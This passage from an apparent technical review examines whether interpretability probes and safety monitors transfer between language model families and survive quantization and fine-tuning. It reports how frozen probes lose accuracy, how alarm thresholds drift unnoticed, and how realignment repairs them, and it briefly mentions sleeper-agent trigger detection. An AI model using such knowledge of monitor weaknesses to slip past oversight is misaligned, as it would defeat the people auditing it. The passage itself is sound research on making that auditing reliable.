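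The main evidence, as Koepke and colleagues describe it, comes from Huh's team, who took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 at the best pair of layers. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that this trend was much clearer for neighbour overlap than for CKA, where Huh's team called it "very weak".

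Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration cut that to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on Procrustes rotation, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are, which they named the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

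Neighbour overlap kept its trend partly because there was little inflation to remove. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), about 1 per cent here, and does not depend on width. It is also a less strict measure, since two models can order distances in the same way even if every distance differs.

The mathematics of chance scores and layer search applies to any two networks, including two language models. But every pair of trained models that Gröger and colleagues compared consisted of a language model and an image or video model, so their results don't show that the similarity between two language models is an artefact. Their results also concern whether similarity rises with capability, not whether two particular models are similar enough for a probe trained on one to work on the other.

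### What do the models share?

Several groups have since disputed how to interpret these results. Koepke and colleagues argue that even the neighbour evidence is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1 per cent, and in such a small collection even an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models for the same kind of data, such as two language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Longer captions increased the overlap between image and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models form similar broad categories but organise the details differently.

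You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that models converge on which items are related, at every scale, and much less on the distances between them. They point out that Gröger's local and global scores differed in more than scale, because the local score used only which items are related, while the global scores also depended on distances. For a global score that doesn't compare distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The share of links common to both models' trees also rose with capability after calibration. They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. At a setting where a 10 per cent difference in length removes about 60 per cent of a link's weight, the local score kept 39 per cent of its original value and the global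 score 35 per cent. Stricter settings also weakened the trend with capability.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both the tree score and Gröger's calibration. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The tree score therefore mostly repeats a neighbour score with k = 1, which weakens the evidence for global structure. They also found that Gröger's calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of the highest score over layers grows with the number of directions that a model's activations effectively use, so calibration lowers the scores of models that use more directions by a larger amount. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, the trend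 in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Some tests of similarity are stricter than others. If two models have identical distances between all texts, they must also have identical neighbours, but models with identical neighbours can have different distances. Two models can therefore pass one group's test and fail another's without either group being wrong. Auditing tools also differ in the similarity they require. A tool that retrieves similar texts needs only shared neighbours, whereas a probe with a fixed threshold also depends on distances.

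Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why neighbours might match when distances do not. They model an activation as

activation = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes an item has, and is the same for every model. M lists how strongly a particular model represents each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the model's directions for the attributes. Items that share many attributes are close together in any good model, but how close depends on M and A. The account also suggests that some of the link between width and CKA is real. Wider models have room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular and so interfere less, which would bring each model's similarities between items closer to those given by the shared Z.

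Their experiments are consistent with this account, although the models had at most 4 billion parameters. Subtracting each model's mean activation increased neighbour overlap for every pair of models they tried. Common words matched better than rare ones, and the mismatch was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if limited data caused it. If concepts behave like words, the unusual ones that auditors most want to find will tend to match worst.

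In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) invented pairs of languages with the same high-level grammar but different low-level rules and words, and derived what an ideal next-token predictor would compute at each step. A sentence and its translation should look most similar in the middle of that computation, where it deals with the shared high-level grammar. Small transformers trained on these languages showed the same pattern, even when separate models had each learned only one language.

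Doshi and colleagues distinguish this kind of similarity from alignment, in which shared information lies along the same directions and a probe transfers without refitting. In models trained on both languages, alignment appeared only when enough training sentences mixed the two. CKA and neighbour overlap cannot detect alignment, because rotating one set of activations does not change either score. An auditor would therefore still need a map between the two sets of activations, even if the score were perfect.

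Even a perfect similarity score would not settle what two models' internal states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone does not settle whether the state represents dogs or anything that looks like one. The paper proposes examining how later parts of the model use the state, which similarity scores do not measure.

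### Pairs of language models

Language models resemble one another far more than they resemble vision models. Murphy and Brostow found an average debiased CKA of 0.76 across 207 pairs of models from five families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured activations for 1,456 common words, so similarity may be lower for rarer material. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered detailed image descriptions within a single category. The orderings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across families. Models trained on separate languages were less similar when the languages were distant, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

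Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found much weaker agreement on fine detail. They compared 16 models, ranging from GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, on sentences from the web. Across all pairs of sentences, the correlation between two models' distance rankings averaged about 0.53. For pairs in which one sentence was among the other's closest 0.5 per cent, it fell to about 0.10. Part of the drop occurs because small errors easily reorder distances that are nearly equal. The difference from Koepke's result may also come from the choice of models and texts, because long descriptions of images contain more for models to represent similarly than single sentences do.

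Wu and Khosla found strong global agreement and weak local agreement. They explain that this is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Gröger and colleagues, who studied which kind of agreement grows as models improve rather than which kind is stronger within a given pair.

Wu and Khosla also defined fine distinctions by grouping sentences that were alike in one chosen respect, rather than by closeness in activation space. Agreement within groups of paraphrases was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for unrelated sentences, but it fell to 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form and different content. In another test, they altered the sentences for one model only and measured how much its match with the other model fell. Changing which part of a sentence a word like "not" or "every" applies to (its logical scope) reduced the match far more than changing who did what to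 whom. If swapping the roles in a sentence hardly affects a similarity score, a high score is poor evidence that both models encode those roles in the same way.

Similar activations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 91 pairs of language models on 800 problems and argues that models can have similar representations but reason differently. A probe trained on one model to detect a behavioural property could therefore fail on another model, even if their activations closely match.

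## Which experiment found the similarity too weak?

In 2026 a researcher working alone, about four weeks into interpretability, tested whether models from different families are similar enough to share auditing tools. This is the forum study that counted the strings common to Gemma's and Qwen's vocabularies. The researcher hoped that an activation oracle like the one Karvonen and colleagues built could be trained on Llama and used on Gemma, or even that one oracle could work on every model. The researcher concluded that different families share broad linguistic and semantic structure, but not enough for fine-grained auditing. Some of the study's measurements are useful, but they don't support a conclusion that strong.

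### Similarity across and within families

The author ran 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text, through six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and compared the models in five pairs. For each pair, the author took residual stream activations at nine evenly spaced depths in each model and computed debiased CKA for all 81 combinations of depths.

| Pair | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
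|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |

The scores are low but above chance. The author shuffled the texts 500 times, and no shuffle matched either the highest or the average real score. Across families, CKA peaked in the late layers and then dropped sharply in the last few. The author attributes this drop to the last layers specialising in predicting tokens from each model's own vocabulary.

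Comparison with the Llama pair makes the other four pairs look worse than they are. The Llama pair's score of 0.914 came from layer 0 of both models, before either had done any computation. Two models with the same tokenizer and similar token vectors would match there anyway. Their final layers also matched closely, at 0.886, but Meta says it made both models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, so they are more closely related than two models of the same family have to be.

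A CKA of 0.2 also doesn't rule out transfer, because the score can be low even when a linear map converts every probe perfectly. The choice of texts may matter too, since Murphy and Brostow found much higher scores when they used common words.

The author found a similarity of 0.2 disappointing compared with the 0.4 to 0.8 that the post attributes to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and blamed the difference on the original paper's use of uncorrected CKA. But *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) relied mainly on nearest-neighbour overlap, whose scores are not comparable with CKA scores. The post also cites Gröger and colleagues as finding that much of the convergence disappeared after calibration, but does not mention that the trend in neighbour overlap remained.

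### Moving probes between models

The author ran the transfer tests on the two Llamas and only one pair from different families, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Gemma and Qwen activations came from layers 18 and 23 respectively, the combination with the highest CKA. The author fitted linear maps between the two models' activations on the 10,000 general texts, trained a probe on labelled examples in one model, and used a map to apply the probe to the other. For comparison, the author also fitted maps on each task's own texts.

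The tasks were to distinguish sports news from other news, toxic text from benign text, and positive film reviews from negative ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

| Task | Llama pair, general map | Llama pair, task map | Gemma and Qwen, general map | Gemma and Qwen, task map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 97 | about the same | 71.3 | 50.2 |
| Toxicity | 73.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
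| Sentiment | 67–75 | 81.1 | about 50 | about 50 |

The author called transfer within Llama strong, at over 90 per cent of the native probe's accuracy on average. That description is fair for topic, where the native probe scored 98.6 per cent. On sentiment, the native probe scored 86.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent, and the general map kept only 46 to 69 per cent of the native probe's margin over guessing.

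The Llama results also show how a map can lose information about a property. The author tried maps of limited rank, which carry over only a set number of directions. Topic accuracy was about 50 per cent with 4 directions and barely better with 32, but it reached 97 per cent with 128. The topic information evidently did not lie along the few directions that such a map preserves first. For maps between Gemma and Qwen, using up to 256 directions did not help with toxicity or sentiment.

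The oddest result is that, on topic, the map fitted on news articles did far worse than the one fitted on general text. The general map scored 71.3 per cent, so some linear map can carry at least that much information about topic between these two models. Fitting on news articles chooses from the same set of maps using more relevant data, so if the resulting map does no better than guessing, something went wrong in the fitting. A procedure that lost available information about topic could also have lost information about sentiment.

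Overfitting is the most obvious explanation. Each number that a full map predicts depends on up to 2,304 weights, and a labelled task set may contain fewer texts than that. But maps fitted on task data worked well between the two Llamas, so a shortage of data may not fully explain the result.

The sentiment probe could have failed simply because a map fitted on general text shifted the scores of all film reviews upwards. The probe could then classify every review as positive and score 50 per cent on a balanced set, even if it ranked the reviews perfectly. The post reports accuracy but not AUROC, which measures ranking and would be unaffected by a uniform shift. Such a shift would not explain why the task maps failed, because fitting on the reviews themselves should remove it.

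The post is also inconsistent about the direction of translation. Its overview describes translating model B's activations into model A's space and reading them with A's probe, which is what an auditor would want. The detailed method instead translates A's activations and reads them with B's probe. If the detailed account is right, the Gemma-to-Qwen results show how well a Qwen probe monitors Gemma.

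### The 10.3 per cent ceiling

The author then tried a more demanding task, using a linear probe to predict the next token. A full map between the final layers of the two Llamas gave 58.9 per cent accuracy, which is 93 per cent of the native probe's 63.4 per cent. A map limited to 4 directions gave only 19.1 per cent. The full map's success is less surprising given Lee and Kondor's theorem, which implies that models with the same vocabulary and very similar predictions should have final layers that are close to linearly related.

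Gemma and Qwen have different vocabularies, so the author limited the test to the 500 most frequent strings that both contain. Native probes scored 66.8 per cent for Gemma and 75.3 per cent for Qwen, while the transferred probe scored 4.9 per cent. The author compared this with a ceiling of 10.3 per cent, described as how often the two models' next-token predictions agree in the same context, and acknowledged that this low agreement, rather than the map, might explain the poor transfer.

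But the ceiling is hard to reconcile with the native scores. Suppose that both probes faced the same positions in the text and the same correct answers. Since Gemma's was right 66.8 per cent of the time and Qwen's 75.3 per cent, the share of positions where both were right must be at least

66.8 + 75.3 − 100 = 42.1 per cent

If the two models had been predicting the same tokens, two accurate probes would have agreed more than 10.3 per cent of the time, so the models must mostly have been predicting different tokens.

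A likely explanation is that the two models' tokenizers split text differently. Suppose Gemma's tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens and Qwen's cuts it into 105. The first 60 tokens would cover about 60 per cent of the passage for Gemma and 57 per cent for Qwen, so the next word would be different for each. If the author matched activations by token number, or cut texts off after a fixed number of tokens, most of the pairs would have come from different places in the text. Some agreement would remain, because words such as "the" are common everywhere. This is an inference from the published scores, as the post does not describe how the author aligned the two tokenizations.

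If the inference is right, we can learn almost nothing from the 4.9 per cent about how similar Gemma and Qwen are. Even taking the ceiling at face value, the transfer looks better on a looser test that counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the top five. The transferred probe scored 18.0 per cent on that test, against a ceiling of 20.2.

The same mistake could have affected the earlier tests. The two Llamas share a tokenizer, so their token positions always match, and any misalignment would lower only the cross-family scores. Averaging activations over a whole text would largely avoid the problem, but using the last token of a shortened text would not. The post does not specify which method the author used.

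Misalignment may also undermine the evidence for shared linguistic structure. The author used a probe to predict the next token's part of speech, such as noun or verb. When transferred between Gemma and Qwen, the probe was right 25 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 37.8 per cent for the native probe. As the author pointed out, a probe can do fairly well on this task by learning that some parts of speech are common. Without the score for always guessing the most common part of speech, it is unclear whether anything about grammar carried over.

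### A later test that matched words

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the alignment problem by pairing activations at the same word. They gave a model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with a rotated and rescaled activation that another model had computed at "France". The swap succeeded if the model answered "Paris".

Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, the median success rate was 41 per cent. Replacing the activation with the model's own activation for "France" worked 55 per cent of the time, and random or shuffled rotations never worked more than 2.2 per cent of the time. Success rates averaged about 40 per cent for the 11 pairs from different families and 42 per cent for the nine pairs within a family, a much smaller gap than in the forum study.

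Apart from the change in pairing, Cheng and colleagues chose layers by how well transfer worked on a validation set, whereas the forum study chose them by CKA. They also used a rotation, which did significantly better than ridge regression for 11 pairs and significantly worse for one. The forum study did not try a rotation between Gemma and Qwen because its author wrongly believed that a rotation needs models of equal width.

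Model size differed too. Cheng and colleagues' models had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and every pair from different families included a model with at least 7 billion, so their results don't show that two small models from different families would do as well as larger ones. Cheng and colleagues also used only facts that both models could already recall, which favours the kind of knowledge that models share.

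### From weak transfer to auditing

The forum study did not test any auditing tool, such as an activation oracle, sparse autoencoder or steering vector, on a second model, and none of its models had a hidden trait to find. Its conclusion about fine-grained auditing is an extrapolation from simple probes.

The probe results are a poor guide to harder tasks. The author counted sentiment as a fine-grained property, but sorting reviews into positive and negative is coarse by an auditor's standards. Predicting the exact next token is much finer, but an auditor looking for a concealed objective doesn't need that much detail. A map could preserve the objective even if it lost the difference between "big" and "large", and it could also miss the objective while predicting tokens well.

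The study also can't show how much similarity a tool needs. It tested transfer on only one pair with a high CKA and one with a low CKA, and the pairs also differed in tokenizer and ancestry. The author acknowledged that testing only one pair of each kind was a limitation and that larger models might behave differently.

The study shows that small models from different families are more similar than chance would produce, at least in the four pairs it compared. It also shows that a topic probe can be moved between two closely related Llama models with almost no loss, using a map that needed no labelled texts. But a simple attempt to do the same between Gemma and Qwen can produce probes too inaccurate to use.

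## Does a tool survive an update of its own model?

The forum study's failed transfers between Gemma and Qwen could have come from the models, their tokenizers or the fitted maps. Far fewer things can go wrong when the target is an updated copy of the source. Each of the copy's activations normally has an exact counterpart in the original, so the auditor can apply the old tool without a map, but routine updates still break many probes.

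Developers change a released model in two main ways. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and should leave the outputs nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further in order to change its outputs. A cheap and common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A. Apart from a scaling constant, the updated matrix is

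new W = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and LoRA uses a rank of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA trains the same kind of addition on top of a quantized model.

### How often frozen probes fail

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The probes served as four monitors, for harmful requests, private data, high-stakes situations and prompts that a model should refuse. Each probe read the activation of a prompt's last token at one of six layers. Twelve kinds of update gave 2,520 test cells, each testing one probe on one updated model, excluding quantized versions of Gemma that were not publicly available.

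| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA, added while the model runs | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and holds in both models. The evidence is weaker than the number of cells suggests, though, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from four trained additions per model. The two LoRA rows are nearly the same experiment, since merging BA into W barely changes the computation. QLoRA's higher rate may also reflect its training data, because Duan trained it only on safety examples, while the LoRA average also covers general instructions and the removal of private data.

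The monitors differed even more than the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before the update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms (percentage points) | Median change in recall at 5% false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | 57% | −6.7 | −13.8 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | −10.0 | −8.7 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | −11.7 | −6.9 |
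| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% | −3.3 | −1.7 |

These figures include quantization, which makes up a third of each monitor's cells and caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, 82 to 86 per cent of the private-data cells had a large drop. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most 150 negative examples, so 1 per cent of them is one or two prompts.

Duan suggests that the private-data probe is fragile because it detects a narrow property, whether particular details appear in otherwise similar text. Such a property may lie along directions that carry little of the activations' variance, and fine-tuning could shift those more easily than the directions for a broad distinction such as harmfulness. That would be a problem for fine-grained auditing. But this probe was also the weakest before fine-tuning, and some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the models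 handle private data, so its fragility may have other causes.

All four monitors detect properties of the input. Even the refusal monitor only separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that contain alarming words, using a public set of 450 prompts called XSTest. The correct labels therefore stayed the same after each update, and any loss in performance came from the probe or the activations. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour, so for a probe of a behavioural property, the correct labels could change too.

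### Has the information gone or moved?

An update can erase the information a probe reads or move it to directions the probe does not read. To find out which had happened, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC, so the information had survived in most of these cells.

Tsatsos worked out how much a rotation should cost. Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, and an update turns the direction between their centres by an angle θ. The old probe then keeps this share of the separation available in the updated model:

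share kept = cos θ

If a direction turns by 30 degrees, an old probe keeps 87 per cent of its separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. Tsatsos studied four distilled models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 reasoning model. Based on the angles, the old probes should have kept 82 to 86 per cent of their separation, but they kept 88 to 98 per cent, probably because part of the turn was perpendicular to the probes' weights and so did not affect their scores. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts.

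These results are hard to reconcile with Duan's, since distillation on 800,000 examples is much heavier training than a small LoRA run. However, Tsatsos averaged activations over a prompt's last eight tokens at the best layer, while Duan used only the final token at fixed layers. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) averaged over many tokens, and their LoRA runs lowered the AUROC of a probe at the best layer by a median of only 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference. Layer choice may explain some of it, but Duan found losses at most depths.

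How far a probe's direction moves also depends on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes fitted at successive stages of two OLMo models, starting with the base model, which is trained only to predict text. The directions at the three later stages were within 4 degrees of one another, but they were 44 degrees from the base model's direction in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one. Fine-tuning a model to play a character can also move the direction only slightly. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes refitted on 30 such models were about 14 degrees from the original probe.

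Refitting a probe does not always recover the performance lost when its model is updated. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks a probe while reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing correct code. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted during training fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half the loss. The remaining loss may reflect information that was erased or that persists in a form a linear probe cannot read.

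### Repairing a probe without labels

If the information has only moved, an auditor who still has the original model can try to move it back. Duan's label-free realignment has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, and save both activations for each prompt at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a map A that turns each updated activation into an estimate of the original one.
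3. For every new prompt, apply A to the updated model's activation and give the result to the old probe.

The repaired score is h(Aφ′(x)), where h is the old probe, A is the fitted map and φ′(x) is the updated model's activation for prompt x. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, so the same map can be used for every probe at that layer.

Duan tried this on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111 without new labels. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70. That criterion is lenient, but the typical result was much better. The private-data probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations, and maps fitted after shuffling the pairs, made the probes much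 worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt's two activations.

Duan also tested whether an auditor could predict which probes would fail before running the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations. For an unseen type of update, its predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model the gain was small, from 0.64 to 0.67, but the study had only two models, so the predictor had just one to learn from. An auditor who could recheck only 30 per cent of the cells would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the predictor's ranking. The ranking helps an auditor decide what to check first, but it can't show that an unchecked probe still works.

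### A stable AUROC can hide a broken alarm

Shire and Kim tested whether a threshold set on the original model still gives the same false-alarm rate after an update, which Duan did not test. They used 16 public updates, such as the step from a raw text predictor to its chat version. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and did not adjust it after the update. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

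False alarms rose most when Mistral-7B was turned into a chat model, from 1.0 to 15.1 per cent, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. They fell sharply in only one case, a later Mistral update, where the probe's recall also dropped from 74 to 37 per cent and its AUROC hardly changed. None of the 18 tests met Duan's criteria for a failed probe, so an auditor who checked only AUROC would have missed all ten increases in false alarms and the drop in recall. In two of the ten increases, the update also changed the text placed around each prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

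Realignment did not reliably fix the thresholds. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 tests, nine of them on models they had fine-tuned themselves. The false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with a ridge map and in 13 with a Procrustes rotation. A simpler repair worked better. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from the scores. In the nine tests where they tried this, the average false-alarm rate returned to within 2 per cent of its target. Recall did not always recover, and for the chat version of Mistral-7B it was 35 per cent, compared with 40 per cent before the update.

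### Probes on relative representations

Bakker and Louizos tested probes that may need less repair. These probes read a relative representation, which describes an activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of anchor texts. They trained the probes on XSTest prompts with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then quantized the models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC, where one point is 0.01.

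| Model and update | Standard probe, one layer | Relative probe, six layers together | Relative probe, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, quantized | −3.6 to −2.3 | −0.3 | −2.6 to −2.3 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | −9.8 to −8.0 | −4.2 to −3.3 | −7.4 to −4.0 |
| 7B, quantized | −0.3 to −0.2 | −0.1 to +0.1 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | −8.1 to −4.8 | −1.2 to −0.1 | −13.0 to −6.5 |

The six-layer relative probes held up best after every fine-tuning run. But relative probes that read one layer did worse than standard probes on the fine-tuned 7B model, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers. The comparison did not include a standard probe that read all six layers, which would have separated the effect of combining layers from the effect of using relative probes.

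Duan's most stable monitor used XSTest data, but standard probes lost 5 to 10 points on XSTest here. A probe's fragility therefore depends on the particular fine-tuning as well as the property it detects. QLoRA did consistently more damage than LoRA in Duan's benchmark, but not here.

The anchors can be a source of error. For the results in the table, Bakker and Louizos compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations from the original model. When they recomputed the anchors in the updated model, the six-layer probes' average losses on the 3B model ranged from 3.2 to 6.5 points instead of 3.3 to 4.2. An auditor who moves a probe to a different model has to recompute the anchors because the two models don't share axes, so the table probably overstates how stable the probe would be after such a move.

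### What this implies for more distant models

Similarity scores are poor predictors of these failures. Between Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B, Shire and Kim found a CKA of at least 0.993 at every layer they measured, yet the old threshold produced about three times as many false alarms. Even a nearly perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool will work on the next version of its own model, so a lower score between two model families can't replace testing the tool on the target.

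Tsatsos reviews earlier work in which sparse autoencoders also gave mixed results. In 2024, Connor Kissane and others replaced a chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85 per cent of that ability, compared with 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat model. On an early Gemma model, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Andrey Galichin and others found in 2026 that the base model's features remained relevant after chat training but became active in different patterns. An auditor who relies on a feature's old label could therefore misinterpret the feature even when the reconstruction is good.

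A tool is still more likely to transfer between models that share a base model. Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that detected the trigger worked across agents with different hidden goals only if the agents shared a base model.

Duan's retrained probes also show that even a small update can break a frozen probe while the information remains in the model, so a tool's failure is weak evidence that the target lacks the information. Mapping between unrelated models is harder than in Duan's repairs, where both sets of activations had the same tokens, layers and original axes.

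## Does a closer fit make a tool transfer better?

Alpman and Altun tested probe transfer between every ordered pair of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The map that reproduced the source model's activations least accurately gave the best transferred probes. If similar activations were what made a tool portable, a more accurate map should have given better probes.

### Five maps compared

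They fitted each map on sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, and measured its fit on another 1,000 sentences. The map then turned the target model's activations into estimates of the source model's activations, and the source model's probe scored those estimates. The four tasks were telling harmful requests from harmless ones, unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, true statements from false ones, and hard mathematics problems from easy ones.

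| Map | Variance explained, 20,000 anchors | AUROC across the tasks, 600 anchors | AUROC across the tasks, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation with one overall scale factor | 0.41 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus a neural correction | 0.58 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression, which allows curved maps | 0.66 | 0.856 | 0.875 |

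The fit was measured on new sentences, so the flexible maps had not just memorised their anchor texts. They predicted activations on ordinary text better than the rotation did, but their probes were no better, even with 33 times as many anchors. The differences in AUROC are modest, and a ridge map would still have given a usable probe on most of these tasks. The gap was widest for distinguishing true from false statements, where the rotation scored 0.81 with 600 anchors and the other maps scored 0.69 to 0.75.

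Some of what counts as poor fit doesn't affect ranking. The rotation alone explained only 0.23 of the variance. Multiplying its output by a single scale factor raised that to 0.41 without changing any AUROC.

Between small models that had each learned a single language, the map with the closer fit again did not work better. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* tests whether a sentence's activation, once mapped into the other model, is nearest to the activation of the matching sentence in the other language. An unconstrained linear map fit more closely than a rotation, with a mean squared error of 0.44 against 0.69, but it found the right sentence less often, 81 per cent of the time against 89 per cent.

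### How a better fit can lose a signal

Suppose the source model's activation has two numbers. The first represents topic and has a variance of 100 on ordinary text. The second represents harmfulness and has a variance of 1, because ordinary text contains few harmful requests. The target model's activation has the same two numbers in the same order, each with independent noise of variance 1 added.

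The best rotation leaves both numbers alone. Least squares multiplies each by the share of its variance that the source also has:

100 / 101 = 0.99 for topic, and 1 / 2 = 0.5 for harmfulness

Halving the second number gives the smallest error on ordinary text, because half of that number's variation there is noise.

Now the auditor turns to a set of harmful and harmless requests. The class averages differ by 3 on each number. Within a class, the target's first number has a standard deviation of 3 and its second a standard deviation of 1. The source's probe weights the two numbers equally, so after a map has multiplied them by m₁ and m₂, the separation between the classes is

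d = (3m₁ + 3m₂) / √((3m₁)² + m₂²)

| Map | Variance explained on ordinary text | Separation of the classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 98.0% | 1.90 | 0.91 |
| Least squares | 98.5% | 1.48 | 0.85 |

The least-squares map fits better but gives the worse probe, because it halves the harmfulness signal and leaves the probe relying mostly on topic, which separates these classes poorly. If the probe used only harmfulness, the map would halve every score and the ranking would stay the same.

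Alpman and Altun's measurements fit this account. On the SQuAD sentences, the top quarter of directions held 97 per cent of the variance. But the lower three quarters held 20 per cent of the squared weight in the native probe for true statements and 40 per cent in the one for hard mathematics. Ridge regression kept about 88 per cent of the signal in the top quarter of directions, but only about 12 per cent of the signal in the bottom quarter. In the example, a sevenfold difference like this would lower AUROC to 0.79.

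The best support for the shrinkage account comes from changing the anchor texts. One experiment used ridge regression to predict the source probe's score directly from the target's activation, instead of fitting the full map. With SQuAD anchors, regression scored 0.850 across the four tasks, behind the rotation's 0.878. With unlabelled anchors resembling each task's own prompts, the two methods tied at 0.903 and 0.902. This matches the account's prediction that regression is no longer worse once the anchor texts vary in the way the auditor cares about. For one task, though, the anchors also shared the test prompts' template, which helped both methods.

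An auditor could use this result directly. Six hundred unlabelled prompts from the right domain improved the rotation's AUROC more than an extra 19,400 SQuAD sentences did.

### Why plain probes travel better than tuned ones

Low-variance directions also cause trouble on the probe's side. The simplest linear probe uses the difference of class means: its weights are the average activation of the bad cases minus that of the harmless ones. A more ambitious probe also takes into account how much each direction varies within a class. Alpman and Altun moved gradually between the two with

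w = [(1 − γ)Σ + γsI]⁻¹Δ

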